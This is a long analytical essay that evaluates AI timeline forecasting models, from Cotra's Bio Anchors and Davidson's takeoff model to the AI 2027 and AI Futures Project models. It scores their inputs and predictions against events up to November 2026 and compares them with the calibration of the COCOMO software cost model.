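The returns to research have a firmer basis. Davidson fitted a growth model to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research went with about five doublings in FLOP per dollar. For software, each doubling of cumulative research spending went with 1.25 doublings in efficiency. The software figure is less reliable than it looks, because he followed Cotra in assuming that the relevant algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, while most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. With a doubling time of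 1.25 years, the same method would have given about 2.5 doublings.

He expected investment to accelerate once companies and governments "woke up" to what AI was worth, which he assumed would happen when AI could automate 6% of tasks. His growth rates for that period came partly from other industries. For hardware research he used 17% a year, after looking at how American defence and space research grew after the Second World War. For world spending on AI compute he assumed a doubling every three years, based on chip sales, the time needed to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime.

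The feedback comes from the economics of automation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. Each time step's output determines how much capital, compute and automation there is in the next.

Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so output at least doubles. AI systems may also do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did, but the remaining human tasks hold back the total. A parameter called ρ sets how much they do. If x is the share of tasks automated, output rises by a factor of between

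1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson set ρ at −0.5, which makes the second exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then raises output 2- to 8-fold, and automating three quarters raises it 4- to 64-fold. If ρ were −1, automating three quarters would raise output at most 16-fold. He based his choice of ρ on evidence he described as weakly relevant. The choice matters a great deal because, in his central case, automation shortens the time to cross the gap from about 12 years to 5.

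To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different values. He threw out any draw implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which reduced the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten review, counts sixteen main parameters and fifty others. Davidson found that two of these, R and the size of the gap, have the most influence on how fast AI crosses the gap. He chose one by judgment and took the other from Cotra, so the fitted parts of the model have less influence than these two, which have no data behind them.

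### How METR measures time horizons

Later models relied less on comparisons with the brain and more on tests of what AI systems can do. The most important of these tests come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time people needed to complete it.

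Suppose an agent completes 90% of the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take an hour and 15% of those that take four hours. Its 50% time horizon is one hour. On a curve fitted to these rates, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes, which is its 80% time horizon. Both horizons refer to how long the tasks take people, and the agent itself may finish in a few minutes.

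A model's measured horizon depends partly on its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. METR's original study used basic scaffolds that weren't adjusted for particular tasks. A reader of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, argued that better tools might let a model with a short measured horizon finish much longer jobs. The group replied that METR had since tried other scaffolds and was more confident in its results. The group agreed that it would be reasonable to lower the horizon required for a milestone slightly to account for better tools, but had not estimated by how much.

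### The AI 2027 timelines model

Members of the same group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Its *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods to predict when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

Time-horizon extension extrapolates METR's trend to the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. If, for illustration, the horizon is one hour today and the requirement is 128 hours, or about three working weeks, the horizon must double seven times. At six months per doubling, that would take three and a half years.

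The trend may also be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter, seven doublings take 31 months. Any number of doublings would fit within five years, so the horizon would become infinite by then. The current horizon and the recent doubling time can be estimated from METR's data, but the forecasters had to judge the required horizon and how much the trend would speed up.

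Their second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They forecast when AI systems would reach the top of the benchmark, then added the time needed to get from there to a real superhuman coder. To fit a curve to the scores, they had to choose the maximum score in advance. A critic who writes as titotal objected to this. The forecasters agreed that the maximum was an estimate, but thought a fit with an estimated maximum was better than no fit. They also accepted that their RE-Bench forecasts were inconsistent with the time-horizon trend. The gaps between the benchmark and a real job are also judgements, like the effective FLOP gap in Davidson's model.

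### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, describes a fuller model with three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The third continues until superintelligence.

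Effective compute drives all three stages. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from them. The company uses what it learns to improve its algorithms, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more of the work. The group moved its median date for full automation of coding about three to five years later than in *AI 2027*, more because it modelled this loop better than because of any new data.

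The December version used time horizons for only one purpose, to set R for the Automated Coder. In the notation used earlier:

log(R) = log(C) + (doublings still needed) × (orders of magnitude per doubling)

If effective compute grows 10-fold a year and the horizon doubles every six months, each doubling takes half an order of magnitude of effective compute. The seven doublings in the example above would put R three and a half orders of magnitude above today's largest run.

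The required horizon is very hard to judge. Lifland put it at 125 years of human work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 250,000 hours, or almost 18 doublings from one hour. These would take nine years at six months each, but a little over four years if each doubling after the first took 10% less time than the one before. With a requirement this high, the date depends heavily on whether the trend is superexponential, which cannot yet be determined from METR's measurements.

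Kokotajlo defends the superexponential trend with a simple model. Suppose that the quality of a person's work after t hours is h₀ + h × t, and that of an AI system's is a₀ + a × t. The AI starts ahead (a₀ is larger) but improves more slowly (a is smaller). The person catches up after

(a₀ − h₀) ÷ (h − a) hours

and Kokotajlo treats this as the AI's time horizon. If the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 5 points an hour, an AI that gains 4 points an hour has a horizon of 10 hours. At 4.5 points the horizon is 20 hours, and at 4.9 it is 100. At 5 the person never catches up, and the horizon is infinite. Steady progress in a can therefore produce faster and faster growth in the horizon.

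A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog thought infinite horizons made no sense for any finite system. He noted that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career coding does only ten years of it, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Kokotajlo accepted that straight lines were an oversimplification but said curved ones gave similar results. He also thought it reasonable to combine an ordinary exponential trend with a lower requirement, and users can set the model that way.

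### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the group added two more ways to set R. By then its members doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder.

The method they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume in the simplest version that it grows exponentially. This version needs only three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians are:

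- The uplift today is 2. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 the average was 4.
- The uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. In the surveys, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which is a doubling about every two months. Adjusting for an unusually strong new model gave 3.5 months. He lengthened this to five, partly out of deference to colleagues who had a sense that progress was slower.
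- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A requirement of 32, the median in the full model, would add less than four months. This small difference is an advantage over time horizons, where raising the requirement from three weeks to 125 years added more than five years to the exponential forecast.

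The uncertainty now lies in the starting value, today's uplift. If the uplift is 4, the Automated Coder is 13 months away, and if it is 1.04, 44 months. Better studies could narrow this range, but neither staff surveys nor experiments have yet measured the uplift well.

The full model represents the share of coding tasks that AI can automate as an S-shaped function of capability. The modellers enter today's uplift and its growth rate, then read off the capability at which AI alone would be worth more than the human engineers. They don't enter R in this version.

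The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Revenue has grown 10-fold for every 15 points on the index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow soon, so it used a median of 5-fold to 7-fold a year instead of the measured 10-fold. It then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. This method uses the best records, but revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and the share of compute used to serve customers.

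Each author chooses how much weight to give the three methods, and the model combines the resulting forecasts. As a group, they give uplift the most weight because its value at the milestone is clearer and its growth looks closer to exponential, though they concede that time horizons are easier to measure.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because all three methods use the same forecast of effective compute and he chose the main inputs to each. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, with one exception for Lifland, but admit that they may still have favoured values that fitted their existing views.

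They also adjust the final output by hand. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland lengthened his forecast to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Davidson had adjusted his results by eye. Scoring these published forecasts will therefore test the forecaster along with the model, as with the Function Points estimates in the company Jørgensen studied.

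### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE is the same kind of model as Davidson's. Research improves hardware and algorithms, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more compute. GATE also includes the costs of expanding production quickly, which limit how many chip factories investors can build at once. Users can change the requirement for full automation, the returns to research, and the limits on hardware efficiency.

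That makes GATE more useful for exploring what follows from a given R than for estimating R. Epoch AI says in the documentation that GATE's quantitative predictions are considerably less reliable than the broad patterns it produces. The software may fail to find the right solution for some settings, and Epoch recommends checking surprising results by changing the inputs slightly.

### Has anyone fitted the last step?

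| Model | Size | Parts based on measured trends | Source of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's Bio Anchors | four main components | compute prices, algorithmic efficiency, data needs of networks | biological analogies with judged weights |
| Davidson's model | 16 main parameters and 50 additional ones | returns to hardware and software research | Cotra's distribution, plus a judged gap |
| AI 2027 | two methods | time horizons, RE-Bench scores | a judged horizon, or judged gaps after the benchmark |
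| AI Futures Project's model | five main parameters on its website, plus advanced settings | effective compute, time horizons, revenue, and uplift from surveys | a judged horizon or revenue, or the growth of uplift |
| Epoch AI's GATE | "a large number of parameters" | default values that the user can change | a setting the user can change |

No one has yet observed the final milestone in any of these models, so no one has fitted the link from compute to that milestone using actual cases of it. Other observations do play a part in this last step.

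Cotra and Davidson both used the fact that AI had not yet reached some milestones. Cotra ruled out requirements that past training runs had already met, and Davidson rejected settings under which AI would already have automated more than it had. Such evidence only sets a lower bound on R.

The uplift version of the AI Futures Model goes further by fitting the lower part of the curve that leads to the Automated Coder. Its estimate of R therefore depends on the assumed S-shape. If AI sped up routine coding quickly but made slow progress on the hardest tasks, the milestone could come years later than predicted, even if the figures for today's uplift and growth rate were exactly right. The model allows for such a "long tail" of difficult tasks, but the data so far come from easier tasks.

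The nearest equivalent to Boehm's test on new projects for Davidson's curve would be to measure the effective compute at which AI could readily automate 6% or 20% of cognitive tasks. Either measurement would replace a guess with a data point, but the curve from 20% to 100% would still depend on his estimate of the gap.

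## How have the timeline models' forecasts compared with events so far?

Besides growth rates, researchers can check other parts of a timeline forecast before the milestone arrives. They can check predictions about benchmarks or revenue on the dates the forecasters gave, and the forecast date for the milestone may pass without the milestone being reached.

At least one compute-based forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) has already proved wrong. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, a pioneer of compute-based forecasting, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and both predicted the late 2020s, so their forecasts can be checked soon.

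*Biological Anchors*, an early review of Cotra's report, puts her forecast at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, now thinks her dates were about twenty years too late. He may well be right, but transformative AI has not arrived, so he is comparing her forecast with newer forecasts. Her inputs are easier to judge because there are now several years of data on them.

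### Bio Anchors, input by input

Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million a year later and $1 billion in 2025. The publicly known runs cost less. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022 and that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost $400 million. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra because she was also counting unreleased models, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much. Her growth rate was more accurate than her dollar figures. Her forecast implied that costs would grow 2.2-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, and they grew about 2.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5.

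The superforecasters did far worse on spending, even though they made their forecasts two years later, in the summer of 2022. GPT-4's cost in 2022 already exceeded their forecast for 2024, and the top of their range for 2025 was only about $70 million. Their spending forecast, which was badly wrong within three years, caused much of the forty-year delay that their inputs produced in Cotra's model.

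Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 1.32 times as much each year. Epoch AI estimates the yearly increase at about 1.35 times. This input has been one of her most accurate so far, although she had thought it the most likely to be wrong.

Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs, which increase compute by using the same chips for more time. The omission did little harm, because spending growth and price improvements account for most of the growth in training compute. Spending growth of 2.6-fold a year and price improvements of 1.35-fold a year multiply to 3.5-fold, while estimates of the growth in training compute range from 3.6-fold to about 5-fold a year. That leaves a factor of 1.0 to 1.4 a year for longer runs and everything else.

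Cotra's large error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would improve 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year, but Scott Alexander gives the measured rate as 3-fold on Astral Codex Ten. He blames her reliance on image classification, an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Later research found that the apparent rate of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

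That can't be the whole explanation, because a 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found a halving time of nine months for image recognition too, equivalent to a 2.5-fold improvement each year. The other evidence Cotra had looked at also suggested slower progress than this. The running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over two decades, and an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. When she lengthened the halving times, she warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to shorten them.

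| Input | Cotra's forecast (growth per year) | Estimated growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.2 until 2025, then 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| Length of training runs | no change | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3 |

The last figure is much less certain than the others because algorithmic progress can't be read from purchase records. Cotra's rate is well below the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* but still within the paper's very wide range.

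### How one growth rate moves the date

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 may be a mistake, because he gives the same figure for the measured growth of compute alone, without algorithmic gains.

The original settings of Davidson's model imply a lower total, about 2.5 a year. In those settings, world output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on AI chips grows 19%, and the share of those chips used for training grows 55%, which together give a factor of 1.90. Research inputs to software grow 18% a year, and efficiency doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of inputs, which gives another factor of 1.23. The product is 2.3, and slow gains in hardware and population account for the rest. Cotra's own inputs multiply to about 3.8 a year up to 2025, close to Alexander's figure,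 but only 2.4 a year from then until 2040.

The difference matters for deciding what went wrong. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. A simplified version of the forecast, which starts in 2020 and keeps growth constant, gives these dates:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
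| Alexander's figure for the expected total | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Original settings, with compute growth corrected | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Original settings, with algorithms corrected | 5.8 | 16 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithms alone brings the date forward by 14 years, and correcting compute alone by 12, so a single bad input did not cause the whole miss. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 58% of the shortfall if the expected total was 2.5 and 77% if it was 3.6.

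Most of the error in Cotra's compute forecast is also still in the future. She was close on spending and prices up to 2025, but her forecast then falls behind because she expected spending to slow. If companies run short of money or electricity in the next few years, her compute forecast will look better than it does now.

### Was the method sound?

In his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that AI has improved since 2020 for the reason Cotra gave, which is that companies built far more computing power. He also argues that progress has been smooth enough to measure in effective compute, with only two breaks in the trend. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, before her forecast, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers let models use more compute on each problem. Correcting two growth rates in Cotra's formula brings its date close to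 the dates most forecasters now give.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, had rejected the whole approach. He didn't believe that anyone could infer how much compute AI would need from the brain's computation, let alone evolution's. He also expected new ideas that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent, much as nobody could build a useful aeroplane in 1900 but many people could in 1920. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. He once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

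Yudkowsky's defenders grant that rough calculations often work. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. But this only helps when every input has some connection to the answer, and they think the evolution anchor has none. More than 90% of its computation comes from nematode worms, and it is hard to see why worm nervous systems would help us estimate what it takes to build a human-level mind. Averaging the anchor with better estimates hides this problem, even if its error happens to offset an error in the other direction.

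They also count the move around 2024 from larger training runs towards letting models think for longer as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The usual reply is that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

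The data since 2020 test the growth rate, but Yudkowsky's main complaint was about R, so six years of measurements have done little to settle it. Cotra's formula now gives dates similar to those of other current forecasts, but this isn't strong evidence for her R, because several of those forecasts come from models derived from hers. Yudkowsky was right to expect that 2050 would come to look too late. So far, this has happened mainly because deep learning improved faster than Cotra assumed, a possibility her model allowed for.

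The criticism that has held up best came from the blogger nostalgebraist, who pointed out, almost in passing, that the model's forecast for algorithms rested on one paper and very little research. Though elaborate, the model depended on one or two weak numbers. His main claim was that the model amounted to an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper at the historical rate. Alexander thinks this was wrong, or at least unimportant, since AGI now seems likely to arrive before that trend ends.

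*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time on the distribution for R and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithms. She gave R a range of more than twenty orders of magnitude but used single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this made the result look more certain than it was. The table above shows how much uncertainty she left out. A range for algorithmic progress that ran up to 3-fold would have included a date of 2036 even with no change to R. Cotra's published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

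### How the AI 2027 scenario has done

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easier to score because they include many dated predictions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave numbers for benchmarks, revenue and computing power from mid-2025 onwards. The group has since graded its own forecasts.

It measures pace. If the scenario has a number rising by a certain amount in six months and the real rise takes nine, the pace is 67%. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, the overall pace for 2025 was about 65%:

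| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | rapid growth | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
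| Speed-up of AI software research | rising steadily | well behind |

The total depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, so a plain average over predictions gives 75% and the median is 84%. The group preferred to average within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%, because it considers compute less informative than capabilities. This is a reasonable choice, but the group made it while grading its own predictions.

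For time horizons, the score depends on which version of the forecast is used. Measured progress was at 104% of the pace of a central run of the group's model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was only 66% of the pace shown on the graph the group originally published, because that graph contained an error.

The qualitative predictions mostly came true, though the authors admit that some were easy. Coding agents took on longer jobs, and personal assistants that could order food or book travel struggled to find users. The authors had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but in February they estimated its lead at two months or less.

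Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. Part of this increase may come from changes in which predictions they scored and how. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. They also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and began scoring the speed-up of research separately for public and internal models. Dropping the SWE-bench miss raises the average, but dropping the compute predictions, which were mostly on pace, probably lowers it, so the net effect is unclear.

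The scenario's least accurate forecast in August was about public attention. It had AI rising quickly in a survey of what Americans care about, but the results had hardly changed. The authors suspect the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a national priority by mid-2026, and the authors saw no sign of either. The leading companies were also less secure than the scenario's fictional one, which by then can keep out criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees.

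Stretching the scenario's timeline converts the observed pace into new dates. The scenario's takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, starts 21 months after publication and takes up all of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and staff. The method assumes that all the indicators advance at the same fraction of the predicted pace and that this fraction stays constant, but neither assumption held through the autumn.

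### The estimate of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that models at the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of that acceleration.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. That put reality five months ahead of the scenario it had trailed in August. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive the group had made with its current model, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, meaning a system for which a company would give up its entire human research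 staff.

If the 1.7 figure is right, it is the clearest failure so far of an intermediate forecast from the AI Futures Model, and the forecast was too slow. But the evidence for it is uneven. The doubling comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. METR also warns that much of what it saw had several plausible readings. If progress had sped up only 1.3 times, the AI-driven part would be about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

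Cotra herself takes the result very seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she points out that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done:

- Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. To double the total, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast.
- Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and compute matter about equally, speeding up algorithms by a factor of two to three takes a speed-up in labour of that factor squared, or four to nine.
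- New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which might raise the required speed-up to about ten.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was three decades away. Anthropic's staff have since reported a speed-up of about twelve times in informal polls, which she found surprisingly close. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

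The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks people have moved their forecasts too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026), he argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, it could account for a 1.24-fold speed-up without any more help from AI. He also finds the staff's reports implausible, because even a sevenfold speed-up in labour would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models.

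OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest models instead of an older one, and they typically answered 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Asking what researchers would trade is better than asking how much faster they work, but this survey covers a different company and compares new models with older ones rather than with no AI.

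In February, the authors estimated that the speed-up of research was progressing at only 17% of the scenario's pace, largely because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. By November, they considered it the measure on which reality was ahead of the scenario. Both assessments may be right, but a pace that can change this much in nine months is a poor basis for extending the scenario's timeline.

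People who made forecasts without such models did not generally do better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

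### The model against its author

The AI 2027 timelines model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland, who built it, moved his own forecast to 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. The faulty graph suggests that he had good reason to expect them.

Both dates are later than the scenario's, which has the superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. March 2027 was 23 months after publication and the model's median, December 2028, was 44 months after, so the median corresponds to 52% of the scenario's pace. A date in 2030 corresponds to between 34% and 40%. At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, AI progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than implied by the model's median or the date Lifland considered most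 reasonable.

Lifland drew a different lesson in the August update he wrote with colleagues. He said that 2030 now looked more accurate than December 2028 and that he was glad to have made the adjustment. He adjusted the new model's forecast by less because the group had tested it more thoroughly. His median for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was then January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. That range is so wide that almost nothing in the next few years could show it to be wrong.

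Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030, but his median had moved two years closer in less than eight months. The median was late 2029 when the new model came out, mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and November 2027 by August.

In the November update, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such a system would have to write code as well as do research, so if they are right, December 2028 and 2030 were both too late and the unadjusted model was closer. Lifland's correction, which had looked wise in August, therefore looked mistaken by November, although neither date had arrived.

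## Do more parameters make the forecasts better?

Lifland moved his own forecast later because he expected his model to contain mistakes he had not found. Adding parameters creates more places for such mistakes, but leaving out an important factor also makes a model wrong. Boehm's group faced both risks in the 1990s when it rebuilt COCOMO for newer ways of developing software.

### Fitting COCOMO II

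COCOMO II has 17 effort multipliers, two more than the original. Five "scale factors", such as how well the team works together and whether it has built anything similar before, replace the three modes:

effort = a × KSLOC^(b + 0.01 × sum of the scale factors) × (product of the effort multipliers)

By default, a is 2.94 and b is 0.91. The scale factors put the exponent between about 0.97 and 1.23, depending on their ratings. Going from the best ratings to the worst therefore multiplies the effort by 3.3 for a program of 100 KSLOC, but only by 1.8 for one of 10 KSLOC.

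That makes 24 constants to estimate. *Calibrating the COCOMO II Post-Architecture model* (Clark, Devnani-Chulani and Boehm, 1998) made the first attempt with 83 projects, or about three and a half per constant. It used multiple regression, which looks for the values that bring the formula closest to the actual effort across all the projects. Some of the results made no sense. For example, the regression implied that writing software for reuse in many products takes less work than writing it for one (Boehm, Abts and Chulani, *Software Development Cost Estimation Approaches*).

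Regression gives results like this when attributes are correlated. Suppose that firms with excellent analysts always have excellent programmers too, and that these firms need half the usual effort. Multipliers of 0.7 for analysts and 0.71 for programmers would explain this, but so would 0.4 and 1.25, which would mean that excellent programmers raise the effort by a quarter. The data contain no firm with excellent analysts and poor programmers, so small random variations in the records determine which pair the regression produces.

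An attribute that rarely varies causes similar trouble. If 80 of the 83 projects had the same rating for reuse, the other three would determine its multiplier. If those three went well for some unrelated reason, reuse would appear to save effort. *Measuring the Heterogeneity of Cross-company Dataset* calls multipliers with the wrong sign the biggest problem in calibrating COCOMO.

Boehm's group first dealt with this by giving the data little weight. In the 1997 version, each constant was 90% expert opinion and 10% regression. If the expert estimate for a rating was 30% more effort and the regression estimate was 20% less, the combined estimate was about 25% more. This removed the absurd results, but it gave the data the same small weight for every attribute, even where the data were good.

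The 2000 version used Bayes' theorem to set a separate weight for each constant. In its general form, the theorem says:

probability of the constants given the data ∝ probability of the data given the constants × prior probability of the constants

The prior came from a Delphi exercise with experts. For a single constant, the calculation reduces to an average in which each source counts in proportion to its precision (1 divided by its variance):

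combined value = (data value ÷ data variance + expert value ÷ expert variance) ÷ (1 ÷ data variance + 1 ÷ expert variance)

Suppose the experts think that a rating adds 20% to the effort, give or take 10 points, while the regression estimates that it saves 10%, give or take 20 points. The variances are 100 and 400, so the experts' estimate gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is a 14% increase. For another attribute, the experts also expect a 20% increase, give or take 10 points, but the regression estimates 8%, give or take 5. Now the regression gets 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 10.4%. The fixed weights used in 1997 would have given 18.8%.

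The share of estimates within 25% of the actual effort rose from 49% with the 1997 version to 68% with the 2000 version, and the share within 30% rose from 52% to 75%. Both versions have the same attributes, so the improvement came from better parameter values rather than more parameters. We can't attribute all of it to the Bayesian method, because the database had also grown to 161 projects. The percentages also measure fit to projects that helped set the constants, rather than accuracy on new projects.

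### How errors combine

COCOMO multiplies its parameter values together, and even good values are slightly wrong. If each of fifteen multipliers is off by 10% in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.1 raised to the square root of 15, or just under 1.5. If all fifteen are off by 10% in the same direction, the factor is 1.1^15, or about 4.2. Going from fifteen multipliers to COCOMO II's seventeen barely changes the typical error but raises the same-direction error to a factor of 5.1.

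One person who chooses all the ratings is quite likely to make errors in the same direction, especially under the kind of pressure Jørgensen and Boehm argued about. So is a forecaster who expects fast progress in AI and has to pick a dozen growth rates.

Leaving out an attribute also causes error, often more than including it with an imprecise value. COCOMO's original multiplier for the strongest analysts is 0.71. Without it, the estimate for a project with those analysts would be 41% too high, so a multiplier that is wrong by 10% is much better than none. An attribute is worth including if the error from misjudging its value is smaller than the error from leaving it out.

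### Is the size of the program enough?

Critics of COCOMO have often said that its multipliers add nothing and that lines of code alone would predict effort just as well. Menzies and colleagues tested this on four sets of projects. They left out one project at a time, trained every method except COCOMO II on the rest, and compared each method's estimate for the missing project with the actual effort. COCOMO II kept its constants from 2000.

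To estimate from size alone, they used the effort of the one or three past projects closest in length. They also tried several methods that researchers had proposed as improvements on COCOMO. A regression tree splits past projects into increasingly similar groups and averages the effort in each. ATLM, which other researchers proposed in 2015 as a standard baseline, fits a new linear regression to the available projects.

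The table gives each method's median error. A score of 100 is as bad as assuming the project will take as much effort as a past project picked at random.

| Projects | COCOMO II | Size alone (better version) | Regression tree | ATLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 from NASA, up to 2010 | 37 | 47 | 46 | 90 |
| 93 from various organisations, up to 2005 | 12 | 21 | 14 | 94 |
| 92 from NASA, up to 1993 | 15 | 23 | 34 | 53 |
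| Boehm's original 63 | 3 | 14 | 13 | 75 |

COCOMO II ranked above size alone on three of the four sets. On the fourth, the 17 newest NASA projects, the difference was too small to count given how widely the errors varied. None of the newer methods ranked above COCOMO II on any set. These methods included TEAK and PEEKING2, which discard unusual projects before making an estimate.

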